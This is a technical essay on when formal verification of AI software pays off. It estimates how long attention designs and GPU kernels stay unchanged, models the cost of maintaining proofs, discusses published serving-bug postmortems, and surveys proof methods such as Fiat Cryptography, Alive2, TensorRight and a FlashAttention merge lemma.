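
The list by Tan and colleagues gives each model's release month and attention design, so we can calculate how long each developer kept one design before releasing a model with another. If we don't count changes that only alter the ratio of the same layer types, the list contains 22 completed periods, ranging from 1 to 20 months with a median of 9.

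That median is too low, because it leaves out designs that were still in use when the list closed. Google's Gemma family, for example, has mixed local and global attention since August 2024. A standard survival estimate (Kaplan–Meier), which includes these unfinished periods, gives a median of about 10 months. The median rises to 12 months if the side models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai released in August and September 2026 are not counted as replacements for their main designs.

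The data support an estimate of "about a year" but nothing more precise. The dates are uncertain by a few months. Tan and colleagues place MiniMax-M2 in May 2026, apparently the date of its technical report, whereas Raschka dates its successor, M2.5, to February. Tan and colleagues also leave out the models with latent attention from the French company Mistral, so Mistral's architecture appears to have changed less than it did.

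Releases have become more frequent, but each is no more likely than before to change the attention design. Of the releases before 2026, 10 of 19 changed it, as did 12 of 25 in the first nine months of 2026. These counts exclude the first listed model of each family. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten main releases from three weeks of January and February 2026, several of which reused an existing design. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code between January and June 2026, all with the text architecture of Kimi K2 from July 2025. A proof about the code that serves that architecture could have applied to new models for a year.

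Older designs also come back. MiniMax moved from mostly linear attention to full grouped-query attention, and then to sparse attention. The MiniCPM family went from sparse attention to a linear hybrid, and in September 2026 to full grouped-query attention, the simplest of the three. A proof that looks obsolete may therefore be worth keeping. When a developer moves to a hybrid, it usually keeps the familiar kind of attention in about a quarter of the layers, and any proof about that kind of attention still applies there.

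### What one new model did to the software beneath it

DeepSeek's move from V3 to V4 is the best-documented example of how a change of function spreads. The company kept the transformer, the mixture-of-experts framework and multi-token prediction, and built on V3's training and serving software. But the new attention mechanism and optimizer broke assumptions in code that implements neither.

PagedAttention, a popular way to store keys and values, divides memory into fixed-size blocks. It suits models whose layers all store the same kind of entry for every token. In DeepSeek-V4, layers compress by different factors, some layers discard old tokens, and tokens waiting for compression need their own buffer. DeepSeek reports that this violates basic assumptions of PagedAttention, and it designed a new memory layout together with a new GPU kernel.

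During training, DeepSeek uses a method called ZeRO to divide the optimizer's work among chips. AdamW updates each weight independently, so a developer can split a matrix anywhere. Muon needs the whole gradient matrix, so DeepSeek had to assign complete matrices to chips and balance the load. The new attention also caused a problem when one long text spanned several chips, because a group of tokens due for compression could straddle two of them. In DeepSeek's solution, each chip first passes its last few uncompressed entries to the next chip, and then all the chips share their compressed entries.

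A team that had proved V3's memory manager or distribution plan correct would have had to revisit that proof, although neither component contains an attention formula. Code like this therefore stays unchanged for at most roughly as long as the model does. Code that makes no assumption about the shape of the stored data, such as user authentication code, would not have had to change.

### FlashAttention and four years of chips

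GPU kernels, by contrast, change because the hardware changes. All four versions of FlashAttention evaluate the same formula.

| Version | Published | Main target | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2022 | A100 | 2–3 times as fast as standard PyTorch attention |
| 2 | July 2023 | A100 | Better division of work, but only 35% of the H100's peak speed |
| 3 | July 2024 | H100 | 1.5–2 times as fast as version 2 on the H100, up to 75% of peak |
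| 4 | March 2026 | B200 | Up to 71% of peak |

The intervals between versions are 14, 12 and 20 months. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports the H100 figures for versions 2 and 3. A developer who kept using version 2 would leave about two thirds of the H100's available speed unused, on a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

According to the PyTorch blog, version 3 did not work at all on Blackwell, the generation of the B200, because Nvidia had removed the matrix instruction it relied on. The replacement instruction also needs its data in a different kind of memory. Most of PTX, Nvidia's low-level language, carries over from chip to chip, as published instruction sets usually do, but the instructions that perform most of an AI model's computation do not. Nvidia announced the H100's generation in March 2022 and Blackwell in March 2024, so a machine model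 of Nvidia's fastest matrix instructions has matched the newest chip for only about two years.

Chips within one generation also differ. *MpFA* (2026) explains that GPU kernels written for consumer Blackwell cards cannot make full use of data-centre Blackwell chips, which have extra memory and different matrix instructions. *FLAMIA* (2026), which presents attention GPU kernels from Yandex's research group, reports a difference between two data-centre Blackwell chips: the B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200. This eases the bottleneck that led version 4 to use a polynomial.

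Other programmers began improving on version 4 almost at once. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, beat it by an average of 7.3% on its own set of 24 benchmark cases, in a draft dated six months after its release. However, one common case, the forward pass in which each token attends only to earlier tokens, ran 1.5% slower. Their version also approximates exponentials in 16 bits, which changes the rounding. By November several groups had also published 4-bit variants. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) presents one of these, which a single author wrote with the help of AI tools. This suggests that AI is making GPU kernels cheaper to replace as well as to verify.

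A 7% gain may not justify a new proof, but doubling the speed on a new chip almost certainly does. The useful life of a verified attention GPU kernel is therefore closer to the one or two years between major versions than to the few months between small improvements, if its owner is willing to skip the small ones.

### Languages for GPU kernels, and frameworks

The languages used to write GPU kernels also change. Programmers wrote FlashAttention-3 in C++ with Nvidia's CUTLASS library, and FlashAttention-4 in CuTe DSL, a newer Nvidia language embedded in Python. They chose CuTe DSL partly to avoid long compile times. Stashuk and colleagues, at Meta and Colfax Research, use an extension of Triton. DeepSeek wrote most of V4's GPU kernels in TileLang but used Nvidia's CUDA for the largest one. TileLang's compiler already calls an automatic solver to check properties of array indices. *CAKE* (2026),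 a paper on improving GPU kernels with AI agents, dates Triton to 2019 and Helion, a language from the PyTorch team, to 2025.

The older languages are still used, so the number of languages in use keeps growing. A machine model of Triton would not cover FlashAttention-4, and a model of CuTe DSL would miss most of DeepSeek-V4. All of these languages compile to instructions for the same few chips, so a machine model of those instructions would cover more code. However, it would have to be updated for the instructions that Nvidia replaces with each generation. DeepSeek also tested one of its main techniques on Huawei's chips, which have a different instruction set.

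Frameworks release new versions more often than any of this changes. PyTorch 2.0 came out in March 2023, and the benchmarks in *FLAMIA* from November 2026 use version 2.14, so a new version has come out about every three months. Each PyTorch release comes with a matching version of Triton. vLLM, a widely used serving program, released a new numbered version about every two months in 2025, with smaller releases in between.

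Software versions change more often than the operations a specification relies on. A new PyTorch release may speed up matrix multiplication or add a data type, but it doesn't change the definition of softmax. DeepSeek-V4 is a good test because few models have departed further from the 2017 transformer design. Its technical report defines the new attention mechanism using matrix multiplication, softmax, ReLU and a step that selects the highest scores. DeepSeek says it wrote its own GPU kernels to replace the vast majority of the hundreds of basic PyTorch operations the model would otherwise have used. The model's computation can still be described with those basic operations, even though the code that runs no longer uses most of them.

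### Estimated lifetimes

For designs that are still in use, the estimates below are minimums. The others are the time from one version to its successor.

| Layer | Basis for the estimate | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, softmax and the meaning of basic operations | In use since the first transformers | More than 9 years |
| Normalization and activation function | RMSNorm and SwiGLU, common since about 2023 | More than 3 years |
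| A single attention mechanism, somewhere in current models | Grouped-query since 2023, latent since 2024 | More than 2–3 years |
| Fastest matrix instructions on data-centre GPUs | Nvidia's last two generations | About 2 years |
| Leading public GPU kernel for attention | Three intervals between versions | 12–20 months |
| One developer's complete attention design | 22 completed and 14 unfinished periods | 10–12 months |
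| Framework version | PyTorch 2.0 to 2.14 | About 3 months |

The figures for GPU kernels and instructions are based on very few observations, and they describe attention, which programmers optimize more than almost anything else. Less critical GPU kernels probably last longer, because there is less to gain from rewriting them.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers who publish their designs. Tan and colleagues list no flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic and none of Google's Gemini models. The closest evidence for OpenAI is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from 2025. Raschka lists them under grouped-query attention with a mix of local and global layers, a conventional design for that year, but OpenAI's best models may be designed differently. DeepSeek judged its own V4 to be three to six months behind the strongest closed models in reasoning.

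Closed developers could be changing their systems faster, because they control their own serving software and don't have to wait for public projects to support a new design, or more slowly, because they serve far more users and have more to lose from a faulty update. Outsiders cannot tell which, but the companies could find out from their code history by counting how often each component changed and how many of those changes altered what it computes.

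## How much change can a verification project bear before it stops paying?

Frequent change ruins a verification project only if each change takes a lot of work to absorb. Two changes a year can ruin a project if the team has to redo the proof each time, while fifty small ones may hardly matter if each repair takes only days. A small model shows how much change a project can bear. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real AI project.

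### The break-even rule

Suppose a team proves a component correct and then maintains the proof for as long as the component stays in use.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of the first proof | 20 person-years |
| k | Changes a year that affect the proof | 2 |
| r | Re-verification cost of one change, as a share of C | 0.05 or 1 |
| d | Discount rate | 0.1 a year |
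| b | Yearly benefit of having the proof | To be found |

The first proof ties up labour that the company could have used elsewhere, which costs it dC a year, much like interest on a loan. Upkeep costs another krC a year. The proof pays if its benefit exceeds the two together:

b > C(d + kr)

At r = 0.05, interest and upkeep each come to 2 person-years a year, so b must exceed 4, meaning the proof must be worth more to the company than the work of four engineers. If the team discards the proof at every change and starts again, r = 1 and b must exceed 42. The threshold is the same if the team gives up after the first change, because the proof then has only about half a year to provide benefits worth the 20 person-years spent on it.

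Since k and r appear only as a product, fifty changes a year that each cost 0.2% of the first proof are no worse than two that cost 5%. Counting releases is therefore a poor way to judge whether a component changes too fast to verify. Rearranging the rule gives the number of changes that a project can bear, k < (b/C − d)/r. For a benefit of 10 person-years a year, the limits are:

| Re-verification cost of one change | Changes a year the project can bear |
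|---|---|
| 100% of the first proof | 0.4, or one every two and a half years |
| 20% | 2 |
| 5% | 8 |
| 1% | 40 |

Changes to seL4 covered most of this range, from about 0.1% of the finished proof for a local optimization to 18% for the largest redesign.

When C is low, verification can be worthwhile even if nobody can reuse the proof. If a GPU kernel takes five weeks to verify and its owner replaces it twice a year, redoing the proof each time is worthwhile once the yearly benefit exceeds about eleven weeks of one engineer's work.

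The rule assumes re-verification is instantaneous, so it overstates the value of slow proofs. To redo a 20-person-year proof in six months, a company would need 40 people, and they would finish just as the next change arrived. Even at r = 0.05, if each repair takes three months and the company runs the new code in the meantime, the proof covers the running code only half the time. The benefit of full coverage would then have to be 8 person-years a year, instead of 4, to justify the project.

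### When proofs get cheaper every year

Even a project that passes this test can be worth delaying if AI is making proofs cheaper. Suppose the cost of all proof work falls at a continuous rate g, so that after t years the first proof costs C·e^(−gt). If the cost halves every year, g = 0.69.

Now consider putting the project off for a short time. For each year of delay, the company loses the benefit b. It saves the interest dC and the upkeep krC, and the first proof also becomes cheaper at a rate of gC. It should therefore start once

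b > C(d + kr + g)

where C is the cost of the proof at the time of the decision. For C = 20 and k = 2, the thresholds in person-years a year are:

| | Steady costs | Costs halving yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Proof discarded at each change (r = 1) | 42 | 56 |
| Proof repaired at 5% of its cost (r = 0.05) | 4 | 18 |

For the repairable proof, churn accounts for only 2 of the 18 person-years, while falling costs account for almost 14. For anyone who expects costs to fall that fast, the fall is a much better reason to wait than the instability of the code.

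How much the company gains by waiting depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose the benefit is 10 person-years a year and continues indefinitely. The best time to start is then in about ten months, when the first proof will take 11 person-years. After discounting and subtracting the effort spent on all proofs, the project is worth about 80 person-years if it starts then, 77 if it starts today, and 72 if it starts in three years. Starting a little early therefore loses less than waiting much too long. Waiting matters much more if the benefit is only 4 person-years a year. The project is then worth 17 person-years if it starts today and 28 if it starts in a little over two years.

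### The wait calculation

People have worked through the same problem for computers and starships. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, when astronomers should wait for faster computers instead of starting a long calculation immediately. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months and a calculation would take N months on today's best machine. An astronomer who waits s months and then buys a computer finishes after

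s + N·2^(−s/18) months.

This total is smallest when the calculation takes 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, on the new machine. Anyone whose calculation would take less than that on the current machine should start at once. For a longer calculation, the best wait is 26·ln(N/26) months. If the job would take 41 months, for example, the astronomer should wait a year and will finish about three months sooner than by starting immediately.

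In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) applied what he called the wait calculation to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. At a speed that engineers might manage soon, the voyage would take 12,000 years, and faster ships would overtake the travellers. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that, with growth of 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, when the journey would take 145 years. Waiting beyond that date would only delay arrival.

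A verification team can adopt better tools partway through a project, an option the astronomers' formula leaves out. Suppose a proof would take a team ten years with today's tools, and improving tools double the team's productivity every year. A team that starts now and always uses the latest tools finishes after T years, where (2^T − 1)/ln 2 = 10, so T is about 3.0.

| Plan | Finished after | Years of work by the team |
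|---|---|---|
| Start now and keep today's tools | 10 years | 10 |
| Wait 2.8 years, then keep the tools of that date | 4.2 years | 1.4 |
| Start now and adopt better tools as they appear | 3.0 years | 3.0 |
| Start in one year and adopt better tools | 3.2 years | 2.2 |
| Start in two years and adopt better tools | 3.5 years | 1.5 |

A team that starts now will finish earliest, but it will need about twice the labour of a team that waits 2.8 years. The first year's work is especially inefficient, completing only 14% of the proof. Waiting a year delays the finish by only two months and saves ten months of labour. That delay is worthwhile for a company with few people who can write proofs, but may not be for one that needs the proof urgently.

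The last three plans assume that work done with old tools remains usable with new ones. This assumption can fail, as it did when updates to Isabelle broke the seL4 proofs. The plans also assume that the component doesn't change much before the team finishes. Every plan that involves waiting depends on a forecast. *Simulations* (2012) gives the same advice about computers, but adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. If productivity doubled once and then stopped growing, the team that started immediately would finish after 5.3 years and the team that waited 2.8 years would finish after 7.8. Kennedy likewise argues that leaving earlier may be better if growth rates change.

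A reader of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, raised another objection. In 1982 the reader had spent a year running a computation on a $100,000 machine that a $400 home computer could later do in under two hours. Waiting would have been more efficient, but the reader would have learned nothing, and if every customer had waited, nobody would have paid for the faster machines. Kennedy replied that the calculation is meant for groups racing each other to a destination, not as a reason for everyone to stay at home. The objection has some force for proofs, because a proof library for GPU kernels will exist only if someone writes it, even though general-purpose language models will probably keep improving whether or not anyone verifies a GPU kernel.

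### Uncertainty and deadlines

Even if costs did not fall, a company might wait to learn more, such as whether a new attention design will last. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) calculates what such waiting is worth. It begins with a government considering a canal through the Everglades. If the government waits, it can still build the canal later, but it cannot restore the park after building, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

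In their model, the value of the finished project drifts up and down at random. If it has no upward or downward trend, the owner should invest once that value exceeds m times the cost, where

m = ε/(ε − 1) and ½σ²ε(ε − 1) = d

Here σ is the typical size of the yearly swings in value and d is again the discount rate. With a discount rate of 2% and yearly swings of about 14%, m is 2, so a project is only just worth starting when its estimated value is twice its cost.

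The net value of a maintained proof is (b − krC)/d. If this must exceed mC, the break-even rule becomes b > C(md + kr). With d = 0.1 and swings of 20% a year, roughly those of the stock market, m is about 1.6 and the threshold in the example rises from 4 to 5 person-years a year. With swings of 50%, m is 2.9 and the threshold is 8. Uncertainty therefore raises the threshold less than a yearly halving of costs, which raised it to 18.

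Economists call this approach real options theory, because the right to invest later resembles a financial option to buy a share. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, names its measure of the value of postponing an investment after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Postponing has this value only if the owner learns something by waiting and the investment is irreversible. Verification meets these conditions only in part. Some of the cost of a proof is recoverable, as with seL4's reusable tools and libraries.

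Proofs also resemble large construction projects in that nobody knows how long they will take and the benefits arrive only on completion, a combination the economist Jacco Thijssen models. A half-finished proof is somewhat more useful than a half-built bridge, since it may already have exposed bugs, but it cannot guarantee that none remain.

AI components can also be replaced suddenly, as when Nvidia removed the matrix instruction that FlashAttention-3 relied on. McDonald and Siegel allow the project's value to drop to zero at a random moment and show that this risk acts like a higher discount rate. The risk makes a proof worth less, but it also makes waiting less attractive, because the opportunity may disappear before the owner invests. If the component in the example has an even chance of being replaced within about 17 months, m falls from 2.9 to 1.6, but b has to exceed 21 person-years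 a year because the proof has less time to make up for the work spent on it.

A fixed deadline also reduces the value of waiting. McDonald and Siegel note that a patent with an expiry date is worth less than one that lasts forever, and that on the last possible day the owner should invest if the benefits exceed the costs by any amount. For a proof, when to start depends on the deadline. If a company must have the ten-year proof in three and a half years, it can wait two years before starting, provided it adopts better tools along the way. If it needs the proof in three years, it must start now. With only two years, one team would get through 43% of the work, so the company would need more than two teams, even if they could divide the work perfectly.

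The other kind of deadline is the component's retirement date. Suppose the benefit is 10 person-years a year and the company will retire the component in two years. A proof started today takes 20 person-years of work and returns 18. A proof started ten months from now will take 11 person-years, but with 14 months left it will return slightly less than that, even before upkeep. With these figures, the component is never worth verifying.

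### What is a prevented failure worth?

The benefit b is the hardest input to estimate because it consists mostly of avoided failures. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes several failures that did occur, when bugs made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 when it began on August 5, and 16% in the worst hour of August 31, after a routine change to load balancing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server while using the tool, which is Anthropic's programming assistant. The second bug, a configuration error on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

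The third bug is the most instructive for verification. To choose the next token, the software first selects the most probable candidates, an operation called top-k. Anthropic used a fast approximate version that could miss some unlikely candidates, but a fault in the TPU compiler sometimes made it drop the most likely one. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround happened to hide this fault. They removed it when they rewrote the code in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could succeed on one run and fail on the next.

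The requirement that top-k never drop the most probable token is short and precise, and it does not depend on the model's architecture. A proof about the source code would still have missed the fault if it had assumed, as most such proofs do, that the compiler was correct. Translation validation of the compiler's output might have caught it.

This bug also exposes a weakness in the simple model, which treats b as independent of k. The fault did its damage when engineers changed the code, and more changes mean more chances for that to happen. Let p be the probability that a change introduces a fault that only the proof would catch, and L the loss from that fault. Then b = kpL, and the proof pays if

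k(pL − rC) > dC

If the expected loss avoided per change, pL, is smaller than the effort of re-verification, rC, the proof is never worthwhile, however stable the code. If pL is larger, more frequent change makes the proof more worthwhile. Suppose each change has a one-in-ten chance of introducing a fault that would lose 30 person-years, so pL is 3 person-years, and re-verification takes 1. The proof is then worthwhile if the component changes more than once a year. This fits Amazon's experience with its authorization engine, which it verified because it wanted to change the engine more often.

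Only failures that cheaper checks would miss count towards b. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", meaning small automatic tests of individual functions. Anthropic's remedies included several that required no proof: more sensitive quality checks, a test for unexpected characters, and a switch from approximate to exact top-k, after finding that the exact version no longer slowed the servers much.

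Some faults get past the usual checks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 26, 2026 change meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude repeatedly lost the record of why it was doing things. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and "automated verification", and engineers took over a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.6 missed the bug, but the newer Opus 4.7 found it when given enough of the surrounding code. Better AI can therefore lower the benefit of a proof as well as its cost, because it also improves alternatives such as code review.

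Many failures have causes that no proof about code could rule out. The same update attributes part of the decline in quality to two deliberate choices, a lower default for how long Claude thinks and an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) attributes a 78-minute disruption that December to a misconfigured network, and its *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) attributes another in January to a shortage of computing capacity. Of these eight causes, three were faults in program logic or a compiler, and two were configuration errors, which a proof would catch only if it covered the configuration. The eight are not a random sample, but they suggest that it would be a mistake to credit verification with preventing every outage.

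Anthropic has not published what any of these failures cost. Fortune (2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $30 billion in April 2026, or about $1.2 billion over the forgetting bug's 15 days. At $500,000 per person-year, the loss was about 2.5 person-years if the bug cost 0.1% of that revenue, and about 25 if it cost 1%. With one such failure a year, b would be below the threshold of 4 under the first guess and above the threshold of 18 under the second. No public information shows which guess is closer.

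The other inputs are less troublesome. A company can count k for itself, and the discount rate hardly matters. Varying it between 5% and 15% moves the threshold from 4 only to between 3 and 5. Re-verification cost is well documented for seL4 but much less so for AI software, and raising r from 0.01 to 0.2 moves the threshold from 2.4 to 10. How fast proofs get cheaper matters more. If costs fell by 90% each year instead of 50%, b would have to exceed 50 before it made sense to start.

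For components that protect model weights, b is even harder to estimate because it depends on rare events. If a proof removed a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a theft that would do damage equivalent to 10,000 person-years, it would be worth 10 person-years a year. If the chance were one in a hundred, the proof would be worth 100 person-years a year, enough to justify starting at once under every threshold above, including the one for a proof that the team has to discard twice a year. Much of the harm from stolen weights could also fall on people outside the company, and b will omit that harm if the company counts only its own losses.

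## How can a proof be built to outlast the code it covers?

A team has more influence over re-verification cost than over any other quantity in the break-even rule, and that cost depends heavily on how the team builds the proof. After each change to seL4, people had to repair its proof by hand. The projects below avoided much of that work, either by proving a result that covers more than the current code or by having a program redo the proof.

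### Proving a code generator once

Browsers and servers agree on encryption keys by doing arithmetic on numbers of about 256 bits, modulo a large prime. Processors handle only 32 or 64 bits at a time, so programs split each number into digits, and the fastest split depends on the prime and the processor. For the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19, the fastest split is five 51-bit digits on a 64-bit processor, but ten digits that alternate between 26 and 25 bits on a 32-bit one. Experts used to write separate code for each combination of prime and processor, and anyone verifying it had to start again each time. One project needed 27 times as many annotations for 2²⁵⁵ − 19 as for 2¹²⁷ − 1, although the multiplication algorithm was the same.

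Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019), in *Simple High-Level Code for Cryptographic Arithmetic*, instead verified a program that writes such code. Their system, Fiat Cryptography, works in four steps:

1. A person writes the algorithm once, for any number of digits of any size, and proves in Rocq that it gives the right result.
2. The generator fills in a particular prime and digit layout, then simplifies the program until only a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and similar operations remains.
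3. It calculates the range of every intermediate value and chooses variables large enough to hold them.
4. It prints the result as C code.

The team proved the transformations correct once, so code for a new prime comes with a proof automatically. The team generated code for 80 primes, and Google adopted the system for its cryptographic library, BoringSSL. The library's developers later used it to produce a new version for 64-bit processors without consulting the team. By 2019, about half of web browsers' encrypted connections relied on the generated code. *Fiat Cryptography*, a later set of slides from the project, puts the share at probably over 95%. According to Rocq's *coq-fiat-crypto* page, the generator can now also write Rust, Zig and Go.

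On one common curve, the generated code came within 1% of the speed of hand-written assembly. But on P-256, the most widely used curve at the time, the assembly was about twice as fast, and BoringSSL kept it as an option for servers. The proof covers the C code but not its compilation. When Erbsen and colleagues first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because the compiler, gcc, had mistranslated it.

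GPU kernels for matrix multiplication also have parameters, such as tile size, and one proof about a kernel generator could cover all their values. A new matrix instruction would probably require more proof work, because it changes the operations the generator has to produce.

### Checking each run of a compiler

A verified generator has to be designed for proof from the start, so it is rarely possible to turn an existing compiler into one. LLVM, which compiles C, Rust, Swift and other languages, has about 2.6 million lines of C++. For such compilers, it is more practical to use translation validation, which checks the output of each run against its source. Pnueli and colleagues introduced the method in 1998 to make compiler proofs easier to maintain, according to *Translation Validation for seL4* (2013), slides from NICTA, the Australian institute where seL4 was developed.

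*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) is a validator for LLVM's optimizations. It translates a function into logical formulas before and after an optimization. An automatic solver then looks for an input on which the optimized version could do something the original could not. If the solver proves there is none, the optimization was correct for that function. Developers can rewrite the optimization as often as they like, because the check uses only its input and output.

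The team ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests, which takes about two and a half hours on an eight-core computer. They reported 47 bugs, and developers had fixed 28 by the time the paper appeared. One bug again involved negative zero. LLVM had deleted an addition of +0, which seems to do nothing but turns −0 into +0. Other bugs came from gaps in the specification. For one combination of features, LLVM's manual allowed at least five readings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones.

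Alive2 often gives no definite answer. When the team compiled the database SQLite, Alive2 had about 12,200 pairs of functions to compare. It proved 2,314 correct and found 38 violations, but 7,543 pairs used features it did not support, and most of the rest ran out of time. Alive2 can also miss errors that appear in later iterations of a loop, because it follows each loop for only a fixed number of iterations. The solver is also part of the trusted base, and the team found six bugs that could have made its answers wrong.

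Another validator closed a gap in the seL4 proof, which had covered the C code but assumed the compiler was correct. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein compared that C code with the machine code that gcc produced from it. They converted both into graphs of simple steps, using a model of Arm processors for the machine code, and used solvers to prove that the graphs agree. For a loop, their tool looks for a point that both versions pass once per iteration, then proves by induction that the variables match there every time.

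With light optimization, the tool proved 234 of 260 functions correct. The proofs took 59 minutes, and preparing the machine code took another 6 to 8 hours. Most of the other 26 control hardware directly, and the original proof had left those out too. The tool succeeded on only 145 of 225 functions at the higher optimization level that seL4 normally uses. Using the lower level makes seL4 15–20% slower. The team found no compiler bugs. Sewell later argued in a doctoral thesis that the method is very flexible, because it handles many complex transformations without anyone having to address each one separately. But Sewell and colleagues had to adjust part of the tool every time they switched gcc versions.

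### Rewrite rules for tensors of every size

A compiler for AI models applies the same rewrite rules to many models, so proving a rule once can take less work than checking each result. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this for XLA, the compiler behind Google's JAX and TensorFlow frameworks. One part of XLA has 175 rules that each replace a group of operations with a more efficient equivalent. Most should hold for tensors (arrays of numbers) with any number of axes, each of any length.

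The paper gives an example of a rule that is correct for lists, which have one axis, but wrong for tables and everything larger, so checking small cases does not by itself prove a rule. Solvers can reason about unknown lengths but not about an unknown number of axes. The paper therefore proves that if a rule fails for a tensor with many axes, it also fails for one with few. Preserving the failure requires keeping at most one axis for each condition in the rule and one for each pair of places where the rule reads the same tensor. With n reads and m conditions, that is at most n(n − 1)/2 + m axes, and the rest can be removed. A rule that holds up to that number of axes therefore holds for any number.

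TensorRight proved 115 of the 175 rules, 108 of them in less than a second each. XLA's programmers had restricted one rule about padding because, as they wrote in a comment, "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a more general version without the restriction.

The system cannot express the 29 rules that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory, such as those for reshaping. It also treats numbers as real numbers and ignores rounding. Arora and colleagues rewrote each rule in their own language, so their proofs would not reveal a mistake in the C++ code that applies the rule. For rules that regroup a sum, a person usually had to give a hint about which terms on the two sides correspond.

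### Why attention can be computed in blocks

FlashAttention relies on regrouping a sum, and the proof that this is correct is short. For a single query, let sᵢ = q·kᵢ/√d be the score of token i. For a block of tokens, define three quantities, with each sum running over the block:

m = the largest sᵢ

l = Σ exp(sᵢ − m)

o = Σ exp(sᵢ − m)vᵢ / l

Subtracting m keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the number format. It also multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so o is exactly the attention output for that block alone.

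Now take two blocks with no token in common, with results m₁, l₁, o₁ and m₂, l₂, o₂, and let m be the larger of m₁ and m₂. For each token in the first block,

exp(sᵢ − m) = a₁·exp(sᵢ − m₁), where a₁ = exp(m₁ − m)

Adding these terms over the first block gives a₁l₁. Multiplying each term by its value vᵢ before adding gives a₁l₁o₁, because l₁o₁ is by definition the sum of exp(sᵢ − m₁)vᵢ. The same holds for the second block with a₂ = exp(m₂ − m). The results for the combined block are therefore

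l = a₁l₁ + a₂l₂

o = (a₁l₁o₁ + a₂l₂o₂) / l

For example, suppose three tokens have scores whose exponentials are 4, 2 and 8, and their values are 1, 4 and 9. Direct computation gives an output of (4·1 + 2·4 + 8·9)/14 = 6. If the first two tokens form one block and the third forms another, then l₁ = 1.5, o₁ = 2, l₂ = 1 and o₂ = 9. Combining the blocks with a₁ = 4/8 = 0.5 and a₂ = 1 gives l = 1.75 and o = (0.5·1.5·2 + 9)/1.75 = 6.

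A block with a single token has m = sᵢ, l = 1 and o = vᵢ, and every merge gives the correct results for the combined block. By induction, any series of merges that uses each token exactly once produces the full attention output, whatever the block sizes and merge order.

This lemma does not depend on threads, memory or chips, so it applies to all four versions of FlashAttention. The derivation never uses the fact that m is the largest score, so it also covers a GPU kernel that subtracts a fixed number instead, like the one by Stashuk and colleagues. With sparse attention, the sums run over only the selected tokens. Only a design without softmax, such as linear attention, makes the lemma irrelevant.

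A proof about the GPU kernel itself must also show that each token ends up in exactly one block and that the code has no data races. Both depend on the chip's instructions and the order in which threads run. When Nvidia removed the matrix instruction that FlashAttention-3 relied on, a team with a verified version would have had to reprove much of this for the new code, but could have kept the lemma.

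The lemma holds only in exact arithmetic, because rounding breaks two rules it relies on, that exp(x + y) = exp(x)·exp(y) and that terms can be added in any order. Masking causes another problem. Programs often exclude a token by setting its score to −∞, and if a block contains only such tokens, sᵢ − m becomes −∞ − (−∞), which is NaN. A proof about real numbers cannot reveal this fault, because −∞ is not a real number.

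### Re-running a proof at every change

Amazon's s2n, which implements the TLS protocol for encrypting internet traffic, also has a proof with stable and changing parts. The company Galois verified several of its components. One of them, HMAC, computes a code that shows whether a message really came from someone who holds the secret key. The proof has four layers:

1. Without the key, nobody can tell HMAC's output from random bits. This requirement almost never changes.
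2. The official definition of HMAC has this property. The definition had changed only once since 2002, in a way that did not affect the results.
3. The result is the same when a program feeds in the message piece by piece.
4. The C code computes what the third layer describes. This code changes often.

People wrote much of the proof for the first three layers. For the fourth, a tool turns the C functions into formulas and a solver compares them with the specification. A programmer who edits the inside of a function therefore usually doesn't need to change the proof. Adding an argument to a function, or a data field that affects the result, does require updating the proof.

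The proofs run automatically whenever someone proposes a change. They ran 956 times in roughly the first year, although many of those changes did not affect verified code. People had to update the proofs only three times, and each time they finished before the code review did. The first proofs had taken about 14 months of work across three components. Even an update that took a full week would have needed less than 2% of that work. *Formal Methods at Scale* (Dodds, Launchbury and Magill) explains that such proofs need careful design at the start, and that production teams would adopt them only if they could often be re-run automatically.

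To keep the HMAC check to about ten minutes, Galois tried only six message lengths for each combination of hash function and key size. These lengths cover every branch of the code, but the result is not a full proof.

Amazon links proofs to code more loosely for Cedar, its other authorization system. De Moura's *Lean*, slides by the creator of that proof assistant, describes how Amazon writes proofs about a model in Lean and compares the model with the production code on about 100 million random inputs every night. Amazon releases no version unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date. Rewriting the production code cannot break these proofs, but the tests could miss a fault that affects only a few rare inputs.

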